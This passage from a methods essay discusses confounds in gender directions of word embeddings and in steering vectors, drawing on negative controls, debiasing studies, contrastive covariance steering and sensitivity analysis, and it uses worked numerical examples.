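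The textbook suggests penalised regression when there are many predictors, but a penalty shrinks the slopes and so leaves some contamination in the direction, as unreliable gaps do. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, caution that an overly powerful model of the confound also removes some of the signal of interest. A more flexible fit can also add noise. For the four target pairs of the running example, adding a squared term for the gap raises the noise variance of the intercept from 1.5 to 7.75. If the effect of frequency seems curved, using control pairs from the same frequency range as the targets adds less noise than fitting a curve.

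Chyzhyk and colleagues also propose testing a model on a subset of the data in which the target and the confound are unrelated, rather than relying on any correction. For a gender direction, this subset would be a few target pairs that are matched for frequency and were not used in the fit. Researchers who balance a list by dropping pairs can use the dropped pairs as a test set by projecting them onto the new direction. If the dropped pairs have much smaller projections than the retained ones, and the removed frequency component doesn't fully explain the gap, the direction fits the trimmed list better than it fits gender.

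## What remains when some confounds are unmeasured

To project out or regress out a nuisance, a researcher must name it and find control pairs or measurements for it. An unmeasured confound is a nuisance attribute that differs across the target pairs but has no control pairs or measurements. For gender, register (how formal a word is) could be an unmeasured confound. In guy/lady, the female word is more formal, and a list with several such pairs would tilt the gender direction towards formality.

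Suppose the running example has register as a third coordinate, and the target pairs share the difference (1, 0.5, 0.4), again with invented numbers. The estimated direction is 32.6 degrees from the true gender axis and has a cosine of 0.337 with the register axis. Removing frequency leaves (1, 0, 0.4), which is closer to the gender axis, at 21.8 degrees, but has a higher cosine with register, 0.371.

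The register component is 0.4 both before and after the correction. The correction shortens the direction, so register makes up a larger share of it, and rescaling the direction to length one enlarges every remaining component. Steering with a vector of fixed length will therefore push about 10% harder towards formal words than before. Adjusting the steering strength to keep the same effect on gender also keeps the effect on register the same.

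### Control pairs that also differ in register

The increase depends on the words in each frequency control pair having the same register, but in real pairs they often don't. For example, "purchase" is rarer and more formal than "buy", while "lad" is rarer and less formal than "boy". Let $k$ be the register difference per unit of frequency in the control pairs, so that their mean difference points along $(0, 1, k)$. Projecting out this direction leaves a register component of $(0.4 - 0.5k)/(1 + k^2)$ and a small frequency component. The stacked regression from the previous section leaves $(1, 0, 0.4 - 0.5k)$.

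| Control pairs | $k$ | Cosine with register after projection | Cosine with register after regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer word less formal, like boy/lad | −0.5 | 0.450 | 0.545 |
| Words matched for register | 0 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Rarer word more formal, like buy/purchase | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.148 |
| Same mix of frequency and register as the target pairs | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A $k$ just above 0.08 is enough to bring the cosine below its original 0.337. So a weak correlation between the two nuisances reverses the increase, if it has the same sign in the control pairs as in the target pairs. If the signs differ, the adjustment adds register. At $k = -0.5$, the regression gives a direction 33.0 degrees from the gender axis, which is slightly worse than no adjustment.

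Impure controls can therefore help, but only by luck. To know which row of the table applies, a researcher would have to rate the control words for formality, and could then measure register in the target pairs too.

### What a negative control can detect

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because people who take a drug often differ from people who don't in ways that nobody recorded. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised a check borrowed from laboratory practice, where experimenters repeat a procedure without the active ingredient. The effect under study can't occur in a negative control, so any effect the analysis still finds must have another cause.

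*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example from flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season, but the association was virtually the same before the season began. A flu vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so the association probably arose because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

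According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a valid control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome of interest, and it must share the main comparison's sources of bias. If the control misses one relevant common cause, a null result doesn't show that there is no bias. They add that researchers cannot test whether the sources of bias are shared.

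For word pairs, the first condition means that both words have the same gender. The second means that they differ in the same nuisance as the target pairs, so a control list can detect only the nuisances in which its pairs differ. In the example, a frequency pair matched for register, (0, 2, 0), projects 0.842 onto the original direction and zero onto the adjusted one. The adjusted direction therefore passes the test, even though its cosine with register is 0.371. Held-out frequency pairs give the same result because they don't differ in register either.

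Synonym pairs can also miss connotation. In bachelor/spinster and master/mistress, the female word has an unflattering sense that the male word lacks, so a gender direction built from such pairs would also point towards unflattering words. Murder/slaying can test whether the direction contains frequency, but both words are about equally grim, so the pair can't detect connotation, however much of it the direction contains. Testing for connotation requires pairs like thrifty/stingy, which differ in how flattering they are but not in gender.

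Researchers seldom explain why a negative control should share the bias of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% gave such an explanation and 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias they were addressing. Researchers using word lists could explain this in one line per control list, saying which differences between the target words the list reproduces and which it holds fixed.

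A positive result is also ambiguous. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) note in *Negative controls: concepts and caveats* that a control can show a biased association even when the main comparison is not confounded, and that opposing biases can cancel in the control and hide confounding.

### Calibrating against many controls

Another approach, which Bots and colleagues attribute to Schuemie and colleagues, uses many negative controls without identifying which biases each one shares with the main comparison. The first study to use it had 37 controls for one question and 67 for another. Each control should show no effect, so the spread of their estimates shows how large systematic errors typically are. The researcher then tests the main result against this spread instead of against zero.

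With word pairs, the controls could be lists for any concept that has nothing to do with gender, such as plurals, capitalisation or verb forms. Suppose that 20 such lists have mean projections onto the gender direction with a standard deviation of 0.6, after allowing for sampling error. A researcher then finds that some new set of word pairs projects 0.9 on average, with a standard error of 0.2. Judged by the standard error alone, this is 4.5 standard errors from zero. Judged against the controls, it is

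$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.2^2}} = 1.42$$

standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable.

The order of the words in each list follows convention (singular before plural, for example), so only the spread of the 20 means is informative, and their average should be set to zero. The calculation also assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the lists cover the range of biases that affect the main result. If none of the lists involves register, the spread will not include the error that register causes. Calibration makes it easier to miss real effects. Park and colleagues' lists would supply 26 controls for a gender direction, but many share words, so they amount to fewer than 26 independent controls.

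### Information that survives projection

A projection can also leave behind part of an attribute that researchers did measure. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for gender. It examined two ways of removing gender from the vectors of neutral words, Hard Debias (Bolukbasi and colleagues) and gender-neutral GloVe. The second method trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

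They ranked words by their original projection onto the difference between "he" and "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They took the most male and most female words and tested whether the two groups could still be told apart after this projection was removed.

| Test | Before Hard Debias | After Hard Debias | Standard GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
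| Clustering 1,000 words into two groups, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 words it was not trained on, accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of original bias with male neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The last two rows use the proportion of a word's nearest neighbours that leaned male along the gender direction of the original embeddings, instead of the word's own projection. After the removal, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions barely changes the distances between words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

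How much survives seems to depend on the embedding, because in Wang and colleagues' tests on GloVe, clustering worked much less well after Hard Debias.

The results don't show that gender itself remains. Gonen and Goldberg's female words include "breastfeeding" and "diets", and their male words include "training_camp" and "knee_surgery". A clustering algorithm could separate family life from sport without any information about gender. This distinction hardly matters for their main worry, that a program for screening CVs could learn to prefer men from such cues.

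Projecting the frequency direction out of the gender direction makes the two orthogonal, but scores on the adjusted direction can still correlate with word frequency through topic or part of speech, since common and rare words differ in both. A researcher can check this without word pairs by scoring every word in the vocabulary on the adjusted direction and correlating the scores with log counts. A non-zero correlation could also reflect a real difference, because words about men and words about women may not be equally common.

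### Changing the training text instead

In their study of Italian nouns, described earlier, Gonen and colleagues compared projection with a change at the source. The similarity gap between same-gender and different-gender nouns was larger in Italian than in the English translations, and zeroing the projections removed only 16.67% of this excess.

The gap exists because the words around a noun agree with it in gender. *Viaggio* (journey, masculine) appears near *lungo* (long), and *gita* (trip, feminine) near *lunga*. A method that learns from neighbouring words will therefore place the two nouns further apart than their meanings warrant. Gonen and colleagues retrained the embeddings after changing the context words but not the nouns. They converted all context words to the feminine form for Italian and to their dictionary forms for German. This removed 91.67% of the excess in Italian and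 100% in German.

The vectors also became slightly better at predicting human ratings of word similarity. On one Italian test, the score rose from 0.548 to 0.577.

Smaller leaks made a large difference. The Italian word *delle* ("of the", feminine plural) has two masculine counterparts, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*. Converting every *delle* to *degli* would mark the formerly feminine nouns with a rare word, so the embeddings could still encode gender through word frequency. Gonen and colleagues therefore chose the form whose frequency was closest to the original's. According to the main text, the method removed only 35.42% of the excess without this step, but a footnote gives the same figure for a version without any of their fixes, so the effect of frequency alone may be smaller.

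Editing the text worked where projection failed because it didn't depend on which directions in the embedding encoded gender. But it required knowing that grammatical agreement was the cause, so it can't remove a confound nobody has thought of. It also required retraining, which is impractical for a large language model. For directions built from prompts, researchers can do something similar by rewriting the prompts so that both sides have the same style and length.

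### Removing nuisances that nobody has named

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), a method that needs no list of nuisances. It uses a set of prompts for each of many concepts. For any one concept, it assumes that directions along which the other concepts' prompts vary a lot are probably nuisances.

1. Average the model's activations over the prompts for each concept, then average these means to get a grand mean.
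2. Subtract the grand mean from the target concept's mean. The result, $\delta_t$, is the steering vector before any correction.
3. For each concept $c$, compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, which records how far its activations lie from the grand mean in every direction.
4. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$, from the scatter of the target: $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{others}}$.
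5. Find the $k$ directions along which $A_t$ is largest (its leading eigenvectors), and keep only the part of $\delta_t$ that lies in their span.

In the running example, let $\delta_t$ be (1, 0.5, 0.4) and let the target's activations have variance 0.2 along each axis around that mean. The other concepts have a scatter of 2 along the axes where the table lists strong variation and 0.2 along the rest. With $r = 1$ and one direction kept, the method gives the following results, rescaled so that the gender component is 1.

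| Other concepts vary strongly along | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0.5, 0.4) |
| Frequency | (1, 0.21, 0.4) |
| Frequency and register | (1, 0.20, 0.16) |
| Gender | (1, 1.81, 1.45) |

In the second row, the method leaves register unchanged because the other concepts' prompts don't vary in it. In the third row, it reduces register by more than half, although nobody has named or measured register. In the last row, the other concepts vary in gender, so the method treats gender as the nuisance and returns a direction that consists mostly of frequency and register.

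The planted topic experiment tests the favourable case. It uses ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The researchers sorted the prompts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic.

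With the natural mix, the uncorrected vector $\delta_t$ scored 0.565. With the skewed data it scored 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so topic made up 72% of its squared length. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. An oracle that used every prompt's topic label to project out the topic direction scored 0.583. CCS closed about 86% of the gap between the uncorrected vector and the oracle without any topic labels.

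This is good evidence that the method can remove a large nuisance that varies within the other concepts. The paper doesn't report whether the other concepts' prompts kept their natural mix of topics in the skewed condition. If they did, the experiment supplied the variation that the method needs. A harder test would plant a nuisance that appears only in the target's prompts, such as an unusual format. The other concepts wouldn't vary along it, so the calculation couldn't distinguish it from the target concept.

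Researchers therefore have to choose other concepts instead of control pairs. The paper reports that adding five to ten other concepts to a general set of concept-free prompts gives most of the benefit. The score peaks at 0.814 with 20 concepts and is lower with 50, possibly because some of the added concepts resemble the target. Estimating a scatter matrix also takes many examples, so 11 word pairs would be far too few.

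The researchers chose the weight $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validating the steering score, which measures the output and not how clean the direction is. The chosen weight was zero for 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model. In those cases, the subspace keeps the directions along which the target's own activations are largest, and the other concepts affect it only through the grand mean. So although CCS beat every other steering method on all four of the paper's benchmarks and all three models, these results are only partly evidence for removing nuisances.

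### How strong would the confound have to be?

When nothing more can be removed, a researcher can still ask how strong an unmeasured confound would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, develop this for linear regression. If a regression omits a confounder, the resulting bias in the coefficient of interest is the product of two quantities:

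$$\text{bias} = \hat\gamma\,\hat\delta.$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is how much the outcome changes per unit of the confounder, with the other regression variables held fixed. The other factor, $\hat\delta$, is how much the confounder differs per unit of the variable of interest, after adjusting for the measured covariates. A confounder causes no bias if either is zero.

The same product applies to a contaminated direction. Suppose the difference between the vectors for "engineer" and "nurse" projects 0.5 onto the adjusted gender direction, and a researcher concludes that the model associates nursing with women. Register could explain the entire projection if the direction's cosine with register, multiplied by the register difference between the two words, equals 0.5. This requires a cosine of 0.5 if the words differ by one unit of register, or 0.25 if they differ by two. People could rate the two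 words for formality without looking at the model, which would leave only the cosine in dispute.

For regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett propose two summary numbers computed from only the coefficient's t-value and the degrees of freedom. For example, a regression across 100 occupations might have the gender score as the outcome, the share of women in each occupation as the variable of interest, and word frequency as a control. In this example, the coefficient on the share of women has a t-value of 4 with 97 degrees of freedom.

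The robustness value is the minimum strength a confounder needs if it is equally related to both variables. It is the share $\rho$ of the remaining variance that the confounder has to explain in each of them, and it satisfies

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 - \rho} = \frac{t^2}{\text{df}} = \frac{16}{97}, \qquad \text{so } \rho = 0.33.$$

An unmeasured confounder that explains less than 33% of the remaining variance in both the gender scores and the share of women can't account for the whole result. Even a confounder that explains all of the remaining variance in the gender scores would have to explain at least $t^2/(t^2 + \text{df}) = 16/113$, or 14%, of the remaining variance in the share of women to do so.

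Whether 33% is a lot depends on what confounders are plausible, which can be judged by comparison with a measured one. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a study of civilians in Darfur, which found that people who had been physically harmed in attacks held more favourable attitudes towards peace. Within a village, the attackers knew almost nothing about the people they targeted, except that they singled out women for sexual violence. Arguably, then, no unmeasured confounder is likely to be as closely related to harm as gender is, and one can ask whether a confounder as strong as gender would change the result. In the regression on occupations, word frequency could be the measured confounder used for comparison.

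Analysts usually make this comparison by estimating how strongly the measured covariate is related to the outcome and assuming that the unmeasured confounder is no stronger. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can mislead, because omitting the confounder distorts the estimates for the measured covariate, even when the two are independent.

The running example has the same problem, even though frequency and register are orthogonal in it. The original direction's cosine with frequency is 0.447 when there is no register difference, but it falls to 0.421 with a register component of 0.4 and to 0.218 with a register component of 2. A stronger unmeasured confound therefore makes the measured one look weaker. In the last case, a researcher who assumed that no other nuisance was stronger than frequency would conclude that the cosine with register was at most 0.218, when it is 0.873.

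Comparing components of the mean difference before rescaling avoids this, because the frequency component is 0.5 in all three cases. For regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett derive a formal bound for a confounder as strong as a chosen covariate, or some multiple of it. Neither method shows that the confounder is no stronger than that. Researchers tend to measure word frequency because counts are easy to obtain, which is no reason to think it is the largest nuisance.

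A second target list can reveal a confound that nobody has measured. Suppose one list has nouns like king/queen and another has first names like John/Mary, both already adjusted for frequency. The nouns share the difference (1, 0, 0.4) and the names, which don't differ in register, share (1, 0, 0). The inner product of the two differences is 1, while the squared length of the noun difference is 1.16. About 14% of the noun difference is therefore specific to that list, which the researcher can see without knowing that the cause is register. If the female names were also more formal by the same 0.4, the inner product would be 1.16 and the confound would go unnoticed. The two lists should therefore have as little in common as possible apart from gender.
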